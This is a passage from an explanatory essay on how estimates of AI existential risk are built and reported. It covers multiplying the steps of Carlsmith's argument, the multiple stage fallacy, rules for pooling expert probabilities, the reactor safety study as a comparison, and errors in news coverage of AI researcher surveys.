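Aschenbrenner's overall figure is a tenth of Carlsmith's, although the two gave identical answers to three of the six questions. They differ on how soon advanced systems will arrive, whether people could still correct a failure, and how bad it would be if AI took over, which are all things they could argue about. Wallace and the engineer both reached 2 percent for nearly opposite reasons, though a survey that collected only final numbers would have recorded them as agreeing. Wallace gives advanced systems only a 10 percent chance of being possible by 2070, but if people have strong reasons to build them and they prove hard to align, he gives great damage a 95 percent chance. The engineer's figures for the same two steps are 90 and 10 percent.

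This is the main argument for splitting the estimate up. Splitting it also lets a reader replace one value and keep the rest, which Carlsmith encourages. Anyone who now considers the first premise certain can change its value from 65 to 100 percent, which raises the product to 7.9 percent.

However, the product of people's estimates for each step does not always match their estimate for the whole argument. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate is 65 percent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2 percent, a fifth of their median for the whole argument. This is not a contradiction, because the median of many people's products need not equal the product of their medians. Their 40 percent for the last premise is also more an ethical judgment than a forecast, since it concerns whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith saw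 little reason to defer to forecasters on that question.

Thorstad's figure amounts to one in five million. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) gives a general reason for caution with results this small. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound, so the full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe given a flawed argument) × P(flawed)

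Suppose a safety report gives a risk of one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated figure. Likewise, someone who held Thorstad's view but allowed a 1 percent chance of having misjudged the problem, and a 1 percent risk in that case, should estimate the risk at about one in 10,000. For a moderate estimate like 5 percent, allowing for such errors can raise or lower the figure.

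### Whether long chains push the answer down

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50 percent chance at each. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself prove that the estimate was wrong, but Silver later accepted that it had been far too low. In titotal's view, the most likely mistake was overlooking how closely the stages were connected. A candidate who has survived the first three is probably stronger than expected, and so has a better than even chance at the fourth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, named this error the multiple stage fallacy.

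Suppose three steps all depend on one hidden fact, such as whether controlling advanced AI is fundamentally hard, and that it is equally likely to be hard or not. Each step has a 90 percent chance of going badly if control is hard and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. Each step's overall chance of going badly is therefore 50 percent, and multiplying the three together gives 12.5 percent. But if the first step goes badly, control is probably hard, so the chance for the second rises to 82 percent. If the second also goes badly, the chance for the third is 89 percent. Multiplying 50, 82 and 89 percent gives the correct result, 36.5 percent, which is about three times as high.

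Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step conditional on the earlier ones, so multiplying them was valid. But Soares, who gave the Harvard talk, argued in his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, that people rarely raise the later numbers enough. It is hard to imagine how your views would change if the earlier steps had already come true. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will stay near 50 percent at every step, so a chain of n steps gives about 1 in 2^n whatever its subject, or 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between these, and Soares suspected that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

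Soares's own quick answers to a three-step version multiplied to 77 percent, and his answers to all six steps multiplied to 69 percent. He attributed the difference to the same bias. Carlsmith's own three-step version still gave about 5 percent, but he doubted that this showed much, since he had long been used to thinking in six steps.

A second criticism is that the catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, for example, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith agrees that multiplying the probabilities gives a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, though he doubts that these other routes account for more than half of that risk.

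Soares's strongest point is that the same method gives a high risk of catastrophe if survival is the outcome that needs several things to go right. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. If those conditions have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 77.5 percent. The three probabilities were not his own estimates, but they look at least as modest as Carlsmith's.

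Carlsmith replied that humanity could survive without meeting all three conditions. For instance, a research community of middling competence might solve an easy problem. He thinks some events really do require many separate things to happen, and gives the example of being hit by lightning while a shark eats you on New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery. The forecaster has to judge how many separate conditions an outcome really has, because no formula can determine that. Soares and Carlsmith disagree about whether disaster or safety needs special circumstances.

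The same suspicion arises for forecasts of AI progress. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of a series of requirements for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In a section on whether this framework is a trick, it concedes that accepting the structure nearly guarantees a small result, and that a chain can miss parallel routes to the same outcome. To defend the framework, it applies the same method to 2100 and gets about 41 percent. This shows that a long chain can produce a large number, although it does not show that the guesses for 2043 were high enough.

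In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends the method from experience. Yudkowsky had cited Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work as an example of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that he had no motive to add extra stages, because he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up. He thinks that listing the steps makes people consider each one and protects them from the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how much a project will take.

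An analysis can also set out the steps without multiplying their probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace how an initial failure might spread, get past safeguards and destroy any chance of recovery, without giving a probability. They argue that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole path. They also reject multiplying the same factors, such as capability and autonomy, for every kind of AI risk, because a person could do great harm with a system that has little autonomy.

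### "Dissolving" AI risk

Carlsmith and his reviewers mostly gave one value per step. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, uses a spread of values instead. Forty-two people with an interest in AI risk estimated six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that AGI exists. Their average answers multiply to 18.7 percent, while their direct estimates of the probability of catastrophe averaged 23.2 percent. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6 and 39.1 percent. Multiplying the steps gave the lower number in both groups, as the critics would predict, but the gap was far smaller than their argument might suggest.

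The essay then uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplies the answers and repeats this 5,000 times. Low answers affect the product more than high ones. Four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent give about 1.3 percent, and a sixth step at 100 percent cannot raise it. Just over half of the 5,000 products were below 3 percent, and about one in twenty was 50 percent or more. The essay's best estimate, 1.6 percent, is their geometric mean of odds, a kind of average that very small values can lower a lot.

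The fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent comes from this choice of average. When a computer draws the answers independently, the ordinary mean of the products is the product of the ordinary means, apart from sampling noise, so it should again be close to 18.7 percent. Uncertainty about the steps spreads the products out without lowering their mean. (One critic gave the ordinary mean of the essay's results as 9.65 percent, which is lower than this rule implies but still six times the headline figure.)

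The critic argued that anyone who has to act on such results needs the ordinary mean. Suppose a bet pays $80 if you win and loses you $20 otherwise, and your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1 or 49 percent. Over many such bets you would win 25 percent of the time and gain an average of $5 per bet, so you should accept. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9 percent, which would lead you to refuse. The essayist replied that the geometric mean is a sensible default for combining different people's forecasts, and that the spread matters more than either average.

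The reply would be stronger if the 5,000 products were forecasts, but most of them combine answers from several people, so perhaps nobody believes them. If they are meant as possible states of the world, the betting argument applies and the ordinary mean is the better summary. The essay's claim that we probably live in a "low-risk world" has a related problem, which the critic illustrated with urns. A 10 percent chance of drawing a dangerous ball can come from two equally likely urns with risks of 9.9 and 10.1 percent. It can also come from a 10 percent chance of an urn with a 99.1 percent risk and a 90 percent chance of one with a 0.1 percent risk. In the second case you very probably face the low-risk urn, but your chance of disaster is still 10 percent. The spread becomes useful if research can find out which urn we face, and the essay recommends spending more on that research.

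Its author also admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Among Carlsmith's reviewers, those who gave a high answer to one step tended to give high answers to others. Answers were positively correlated for 13 of the 15 pairs of steps, though this is weak evidence because there were so few reviewers. Random mixing removes any such pattern. If the 42 respondents' answers were correlated in the same way, the ordinary mean of their own products would probably be higher than 18.7 percent.

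### Where the decimals come from

Multiplication can also make an estimate look more precise than its inputs. Carlsmith's inputs multiply to exactly 5.1376 percent, which he sensibly reported as "~5%". He chose each input to the nearest five percentage points, so rounding alone could make each one up to 2.5 points too high or too low, and the product could be anywhere from 3.9 to 6.6 percent.

Other people keep the decimals. In 2025 a forum writer published a P(doom) of 3.38 percent, and a year later raised it to 17.42 percent. The writer had estimated 11 claims, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that aligning a superintelligence is a tractable problem, any of which might prevent disaster. In 2026 these estimates implied a 42.22 percent risk. The writer then gave 60 percent of the weight to superforecasters, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88 percent, and 40 percent to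 the original figure:

0.88 + 0.4 × (42.22 − 0.88) = 17.42

The writer described the 60 percent weight as largely arbitrary. A weight of 50 percent would have given 21.55, and 70 percent would have given 13.28. Changing the weight by ten points therefore moves the result by about four points either way, yet the result is stated to a hundredth of a point.

Most of the rise came from dropping adjustments that had cut the earlier figure by more than a factor of ten, as the writer explained, and very little came from news about AI. The year before, the 11 claims had implied 37.5 percent, which the new formula would have turned into about 15.5 percent. Someone who saw only 3.38 and 17.42 percent could easily conclude that the danger had grown fivefold in a year.

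### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers faced similar problems in the 1970s, when commercial reactors had too short a history for anyone to count severe accidents. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), in which a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated the risk of such accidents at nuclear power plants. The team followed each possible initial failure, such as a broken pipe, through the success or failure of every safety system, and traced each system's failure back to pumps, valves and operators. They multiplied the probabilities along each path and added up the results, which gave an estimate of about one core meltdown per 20,000 years of operation of a single reactor.

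The commission later appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The group considered the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. But it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the error bounds were greatly understated. Its reasons included sparse data, poor statistics and the difficulty of accounting for common-cause failures, in which a single event such as a fire disables several safety systems at once. Like the hidden fact in the three-step example, a common cause makes later failures much more likely once the first has happened. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had presented the risks to the public.

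Rasmussen's team had failure records for many of the reactor parts and could add up many separate paths to an accident, while Carlsmith had one path and no failure records for any of its six steps. If the reactor study's error bounds were much too narrow, his range of 1 to 40 percent may also be too narrow.

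## Combining many experts' answers into one number

Carlsmith multiplied six numbers of his own, but a survey produces hundreds of answers to the same question. Aggregation, or pooling, means using a rule to turn many people's probabilities into one. The 16.2 percent figure is the ordinary average of 1,321 answers, and other rules applied to the same kind of data give very different results.

The researchers disagreed widely. Kauk reports answers from 0 to 100 percent, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean) of 23 percentage points, which is more than the mean of 16.2 percent. Half of the researchers, about 660 people, answered 5 percent or less, so together they contribute at most 2.5 points to the mean. The highest 5 percent of answers, from about 66 people, were 70 percent or more and contribute at least 3.5 points, which is more than the entire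 lower half contributes.

The mean alone doesn't reveal how the researchers' answers were distributed. It would also have been about 16 percent if 88 percent of them had answered 5 percent and the other 12 percent had been certain of catastrophe, or if all 1,321 had agreed on 16 percent.

### How precise the 16.2 percent is

The usual measure of a mean's precision is its standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers:

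23 / √1,321 ≈ 0.6 percentage points

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 15 to 17.4 percent. This narrow range reflects uncertainty about the average opinion, not about the risk itself, and it doesn't account for the 85 percent who didn't reply or for the wording of the question. With a hundred times as many respondents and the same spread of answers, the standard error would shrink to 0.06 points even if nobody knew any more about AI.

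Grace and colleagues explain that the confidence interval for their forecasts of human-level AI was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because the predictions had converged. The same applies to extinction. If the 149 answers to the general question in 2022 had the same spread as the later ones, their standard error would be about 1.9 percentage points. The threefold gain in precision since then would come entirely from having about nine times as many answers.

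### Five experts and four rules

Suppose five experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 70 percent. The arithmetic mean adds the answers and divides by their number:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

This gives 19.2 percent. The median is the middle answer once they are in order, so it is 5 percent.

To get the geometric mean of odds, you convert each probability p into odds o, multiply the odds together and take the nth root:

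pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p / (1 − p)

The five odds are roughly 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 2.33, and the fifth root of their product is 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 1.05 converts it to a probability, 4.8 percent. Statisticians also call the method logarithmic pooling, because averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer.

Extremizing is a further step that moves the pooled forecast away from 50 percent. You multiply the pooled log-odds by a number greater than one, usually written γ:

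extremized log-odds = γ × pooled log-odds

In the example, the pooled log-odds are −3.0. Multiplying them by γ = 1.5 gives −4.5, a probability of 1.1 percent. The same five opinions have now produced figures from 1.1 to 19.2 percent.

The rules also react differently when a single expert changes her mind:

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million | Highest rises from 70% to 99% | Lowest falls to zero |
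|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 19.2% | 19.2% | 25.0% | 19.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.8% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Extremized, γ = 1.5 | 1.1% | 0.14% | 3.3% | 0% |

The mean barely changes whether an expert answers one in a thousand or one in a million. That loses information if the expert who answers one in a million knows something the others don't. But if she typed a small number only to express "very unlikely", the geometric mean gives her careless answer a lot of influence. If the "1 in X" format lowered the researchers' smallest answers as it did the college graduates', the researchers' mean would barely move, but their geometric mean could fall severalfold.

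A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean of the odds zero, whatever the other experts think, and a single answer of 100 percent makes the pooled probability 100 percent. If a group contains both, the geometric mean is undefined, and software that returns 50 percent in that case is following a convention rather than the rule, according to *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026). The survey of AI researchers contains both. Roughly one answer in twenty, perhaps more, was zero or rounded to it, so an analyst who wanted the geometric mean would first have to replace the zeros with small positive numbers. If 5 percent of the answers are zeros, replacing them with one in a billion instead of one in a thousand halves the pooled odds.

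### What each rule preserves

Taste is a poor basis for choosing between 19 and 5 percent, so statisticians and philosophers have asked which properties a good rule should have. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) surveys the results. One natural requirement is that if everyone gives an event the same probability, the group should give it that probability too. On a yes-or-no question, the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all meet this requirement. Extremizing violates it, since with γ = 1.5 it turns a unanimous 5 percent from five experts into 1.2 percent.

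With three or more outcomes, only the arithmetic mean gives the same combined risk however the outcomes are grouped. Suppose one expert gives extinction 1 percent and disempowerment 9 percent, while another gives extinction 9 percent and disempowerment 1 percent. Both put the chance of either outcome at 10 percent. If you pool geometrically over extinction, disempowerment and neither, then rescale the results to add up to 100 percent, the chance of either falls to 6.25 percent. If you pool over just two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, it stays at 10 percent. Elkin and Pettigrew give a similar example with heavy rain, light rain and no rain. The survey question combines extinction and disempowerment, so an organiser who asked about them separately could get a lower geometric pool from people with the same opinions.

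Medians have a different fault in that they may not add up to 100 percent. Grace and colleagues quote the medians from the 2019 survey of AI researchers for the five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence. They were 20, 27, 16, 10 and 2 percent, a total of 75. This can happen without any error by the surveyors, because the median for each outcome can come from a different person, and different people's answers need not add up to 100. Means always add up to 100 percent if each person's answers do.

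János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, proved a theorem that explains why the mean behaves well. Suppose the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, and equals theirs when they all agree. If there are at least three possible outcomes, the rule for combining their probabilities must be a weighted average.

Averages lack another attractive property, called External Bayesianity. A rule has it if pooling the opinions and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating each opinion first and pooling afterwards. Take two experts at 10 and 50 percent, who learn of a warning sign that both consider nine times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Updating multiplies each person's odds by nine, so they move to 50 and 90 percent, and the mean is now 70. But if they average first, they start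 from 30 percent, and the same update takes them to 79. The geometric mean of odds is 75 percent in either order. (On a yes-or-no question the median of an odd number of experts passes this test as well, since multiplying everyone's odds by nine keeps them in the same order.)

Albert Madansky showed in 1964 that a weighted average always gives the same result whether experts' probabilities are pooled before or after updating on new evidence only if one expert gets all the weight. Together with the theorem about averages, this means that no rule can preserve unanimous answers, treat each event separately, avoid letting one expert decide everything, and always give the same result in either order. Critics and defenders of the mean can therefore each cite a reasonable axiom that the other side's rule breaks.

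Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that the order of combining experts' probabilities and updating them on new evidence should be irrelevant. In their example, Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. When both read that she won, Daniel has made the better prediction, so he deserves more weight in a forecast of today's race. By a 1968 theorem of Howard Raiffa's, each person's weight should be multiplied by the probability that person gave to the evidence, and all the weights then rescaled to add up to one.

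The same repair works for the two AI experts. Suppose the warning sign has a 90 percent chance of appearing if catastrophe is coming and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. The expert who put catastrophe at 10 percent then expected the sign with probability 18 percent, and the expert who put it at 50 percent expected the sign with probability 50 percent. If their weights started out equal, they become 26 and 74 percent after the sign appears. The weighted average of the experts' updated opinions is then 79 percent, the same as if they had pooled their opinions first and then updated. Averaging is therefore consistent with learning from evidence, provided the weights are updated too. A survey organiser who reports a plain mean every year keeps the weights equal, whatever has happened between surveys.

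### Whether the experts know different things

The axioms don't account for where the experts' opinions come from. Tammet and colleagues work out when each of the common rules gives the correct probability. The mean is right when one of several alternatives is true and you don't know which. If each of the five experts has a different theory of how AI will develop, exactly one theory is correct, and you consider them equally likely, then the risk is 19.2 percent. An expert who is certain of safety cannot reduce it to zero, because her theory may be wrong. The geometric mean is right in other cases, for instance when two experts' reports repeat the same evidence.

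Averaging doesn't suit experts who hold separate pieces of evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a doctor who is 97 percent confident in the dose of a drug and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96 percent confident. Averaging would make her slightly less sure. It seems more sensible for her to become surer, since a second competent person has checked the dose and agrees.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a cleaner example. A coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each correctly concludes that the next flip has a two-thirds chance of heads. If they watched the same flip, two thirds is also the right answer for the group. But if they watched different flips, the group has seen two heads, and the right answer is three quarters. Extremizing with γ of about 1.6 gives that answer.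 The experts' forecasts are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in both.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives a second reason to extremize an ordinary mean. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so random errors near either end push the average towards the middle. Suppose everyone's considered opinion is 1 percent, but half of them overstate the odds tenfold and the other half understate them tenfold. They write 9.2 and 0.1 percent, and the mean is 4.6 percent. The median of a large group and the average of the log-odds are much less affected. This is one of the better arguments for preferring the survey's 5 percent to its 16 percent, but it applies only to the part of the spread that is noise. A researcher who answers 70 percent after years of thought really does disagree with one who answers 1 percent.

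Extremizing also depends on a starting point. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) describes it as moving a forecast away from a prior, the probability people would give before they had any specific evidence. The usual formula assumes a prior of 50 percent, which takes the five experts' 4.8 percent down to 1.1. If the prior for a new technology causing a catastrophe of this kind is instead 1 percent, the experts' evidence has raised the probability to 4.8, and extremizing with the same γ of 1.5 raises it further, to 10 percent. Priors between 1 and 50 percent give results between 10 and 1.1 percent. Forecasters can look up how often elections or coups turn out a certain way, but there is no agreed reference class for AI extinction, so there is no agreed direction in which to extremize.

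### Which rule has forecast best

Researchers can compare the rules on questions whose answers become known. For a long time the evidence favoured simple rules. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes a 1993 judgement by Robert Winkler and Roy Poses that simple averages seemed to do at least as well as more complex methods. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested rules on forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The extremized geometric mean of odds did best, and even without extremizing, the geometric mean beat both the mean and the median.

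Results from the forecasting site Metaculus point the same way, though the differences are small. Forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Across about 850 resolved questions, the mean scored 0.138, the median 0.134 and the geometric mean of odds 0.130. Extremizing with γ = 2.5 did not improve the score further. Giving more weight to recent forecasts lowered the mean's score to 0.122, a bigger improvement than switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds.

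The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for ordinary questions, but it is much less clear that it is for extinction. When everyone's forecast lies between 10 and 90 percent, the mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by no more than about three points, so a forecasting tournament mostly tests small differences. The extinction answers are near zero or scattered over several orders of magnitude, where the two methods diverge more.

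The value of γ is harder still to transfer, because analysts choose it based on how underconfident a group has been in the past. In the data that Satopää and colleagues used, the best value lay somewhere between 1.16 and 3.92. For the five experts, 1.16 gives 3 percent and 3.92 gives one in 127,000. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) finds that a small step towards the extremes is more likely to help than to harm when forecasters hold different amounts of information, but that extremizing is not guaranteed to help. This is useful to someone with hundreds of questions, who can expect to be more accurate overall, but it is fairly weak support for dividing a risk by four on one question that will never repeat.

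### When averaging removes errors

Pooling forecasts nearly always beats picking one forecaster at random, whichever pooling rule ranks best. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) illustrates this with ten forecasts per question from one AI system. Their mean scored 0.1140, their median 0.1138, and their mean without the highest and lowest forecast 0.1142. These scores were nearly identical, and all were substantially better than that of a single forecast chosen at random.

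Part of this advantage is a mathematical certainty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that the Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the individual scores. The gap between the two always equals the variance of the forecasts, i.e. the square of their standard deviation:

average individual score = score of the mean + variance

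The variance of the AI researchers' answers is 0.23², or 0.053. If there is no catastrophe, the mean forecast of 16.2 percent will score 0.026 and the average researcher 0.079. If there is a catastrophe, the scores will be 0.702 and 0.755. The mean beats the average researcher by 0.053 either way, and would do so even if the researchers had chosen those answers at random, so its advantage is no evidence that 16.2 percent is accurate. The mean also doesn't beat every researcher. If there is no catastrophe, anyone who answered 5 percent will score 0.0025, about a tenth of the mean's score.

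For the pooled answer to be accurate, the individual errors have to cancel, and they cancel only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose each answer contains an error with a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the mean of n answers is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With no correlation between the researchers' errors, the standard error of the mean falls towards zero as n grows, and for σ = 23 and n = 1,321 it is 0.6 points. With a correlation of just 0.1 it is 7.3 points, and adding respondents can barely lower it. The mean of 1,321 researchers is then about as precise as the mean of ten independent ones. The formula still assumes that the errors average out to zero over the whole profession. If all the researchers' estimates are too high or too low by some shared amount, the mean is off by that full amount.

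Nobody knows how strongly experts' errors about AI risk are correlated, but there are obvious reasons to expect some correlation. The researchers attend the same conferences, read many of the same papers and have heard the same few arguments for and against catastrophe. They also answered on the same percentage scale, so any bias it creates towards answers like 5 and 10 would affect them all. Kauk's language models are probably an extreme case of many answers containing little independent information.

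### Giving better experts more weight

Giving every expert equal weight is still a choice of weights, and anyone who can choose the weights after seeing the answers can steer the result. In Elkin and Pettigrew's running example, three epidemiologists put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20, 60 and 70 percent, for a plain mean of 50. If the third, who does not work directly on polio, gets half as much weight as each of the others, the mean falls to 46. In the AI example, counting the most worried of the five experts twice gives 27.7 percent, while counting the least worried twice gives 16.

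The mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model", which he set out in 1991, weights experts by how well they do on a test. Besides the question of interest, each expert answers seed questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows the answers but the expert doesn't. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The analyst then scores each expert on calibration and informativeness. For a well-calibrated expert answering 20 seed questions, about 18 true values should fall inside the ranges, and roughly half of the 20 should fall above the medians. Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are, because an expert could capture the true values simply by giving very wide ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff.

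Engineers and scientists have used Cooke's method for quantities such as the failure rates of components, where good seed questions exist. AI researchers could answer seed questions about benchmark scores, computing costs or the dates of particular milestones, but it is doubtful that skill at these would identify the people to trust about extinction. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. Weights based on those questions would therefore not have systematically favoured the worried or the unworried, and might have left the group's estimate roughly unchanged. Cooke's method would at least remove people who cannot handle probabilities, which is useful when one answer in twenty is about zero and a few are 100 percent.

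### Letting the experts talk first

All these formulas take the experts' answers as fixed. The Delphi method, which began at the RAND Corporation during the Cold War, tries to improve the answers before they are combined. Experts give estimates and reasons separately, see what the others wrote, and then revise, often over several rounds. In the classic form they stay anonymous, so that people respond to an argument rather than its author's reputation. *AIA Forecaster* reports a small parallel in AI systems. A "supervisor" that worked through the disagreements between individual forecasts did substantially better than averaging them, while changing the type of average made almost no difference.

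Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used a modified Delphi to estimate how much AI helps criminals carry out ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The risk model had ten factors, such as the number of attackers, the chance of success at each stage and the damage per attack. Experts estimated the factors for AI systems at several levels of ability, as measured by the hardest benchmark task a system could complete. For each estimate they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the true value lay in that range, and their reasons. They then discussed the results in an online workshop run by superforecasters and made a second round of estimates individually. The process took weeks or months.

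Even when experts take this much trouble, a pooled figure can hide large differences in how they made their estimates. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as you would expect if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation for each expert varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some evidently took the disagreement into account and others hardly did. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for attackers without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave identical estimates for easy and hard tasks. The team also warns that experts who agree with the group may still be wrong, since "all experts might be far from the true value".

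To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew values for every factor from that person's ranges and calculated the total damage. Each expert was equally likely to be picked, so this is again the arithmetic mean, applied to whole distributions. This method keeps each person's answers together, whereas *'Dissolving' AI Risk* mixes answers from different respondents. Like any arithmetic mean, it is sensitive to high values. The average damage was above the middle half of the simulated results because a minority of very damaging outcomes pulled it up.

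Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at present. They published the numbers so that other experts can identify the specific factor they disagree with and debate it. The survey of AI researchers gives critics much less to examine, because each answer to the extinction question is a single percentage without a range.

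## How survey results are reported

Grace and colleagues posted a first version of their results in January 2024, and by January 4 news sites were reporting a 5 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The same answers would have supported a headline of 16 percent. In their abstract, Grace and colleagues summarized these answers by writing that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

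The 5 percent figure is the median. AI Impacts treats it as the survey's main result, and the January headlines used it. The 16 percent figure is the mean. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, uses it for "machine learning researchers" in a ranking of risk estimates and gives the medians in a note. The lower end of the 38 to 51 percent range, the share of researchers who gave at least 10 percent, comes from a question about "extremely bad" outcomes and the upper end from a question about losing control of AI, so the range is not a margin of error. It would be just as accurate to write that between 49 and 62 percent of researchers gave less than 10 percent, which sounds much calmer.

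Writers can also choose which year's survey to cite. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for If Anyone Builds It, the book that Soares discussed at Harvard, opens with the finding that 48 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. That figure is correct for the 2022 survey, but the page also quotes a statement from 2025, when a newer result was available. The 2023 survey, which had almost five times as many answers to this question, put the share at 38 percent.

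### Mistakes in the news reports

In the survey, 57.8 percent of participants gave at least a 5 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes. Two news reports left out the words "at least". One of them, Fox 32 Chicago's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction*, has an accurate headline but reported that almost 58 percent "said there's a 5% chance". At most 20 percent of participants can have answered 5 percent, because about 38 percent gave 10 percent or more. The article would lead readers to think that a majority had agreed on a single number.

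The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* reports that 48 percent of participants saw a 5 percent chance. That figure covers only the 68 percent of participants who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of that group, 48 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Among the other participants, the share must have been about 78 percent to produce the overall figure of 57.8 percent.

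Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, calls the 5 percent "the mean prediction" and gives the same mean for the question with a 100-year limit. The 5 percent was the median, and the means were 16.2 and 14.4 percent. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reports "an average estimate of 5%". This is defensible because statisticians count the median as a kind of average, but most readers will think of the mean, which was about three times as high. Felton also passed on an error to the public by quoting a passage in which Grace and colleagues wrote "greater than" 10 percent when they should have written "at least".

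Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* gives 5 percent as the chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, but the median answer to the question about loss of control was 10 percent. The article also reports that about half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" chance. That could mean one in a million, but these respondents had answered 5 percent or more. The article quotes in full the warning that the predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth, but the headline a few lines above omits it.

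Other reporters described the same material accurately. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* keeps "or greater" in the headline and the text. It also quotes Grace's remark that the general belief in a real risk is "much more telling than the exact percentage risk". Kestin and Soares give the median, the mean and the number of respondents in one sentence.

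The slip over "greater than" made the researchers look slightly more worried than they were, but the other errors made them look less worried. The headlines also made the results sound more alarming by leaving out disempowerment, and the survey team is partly to blame for that. Grace and colleagues put the results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", although no participant answered that question. Grace now concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that shortening the outcome to "risk of extinction" can mislead, because extinction may bring different causes to mind.

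### Objections to the question

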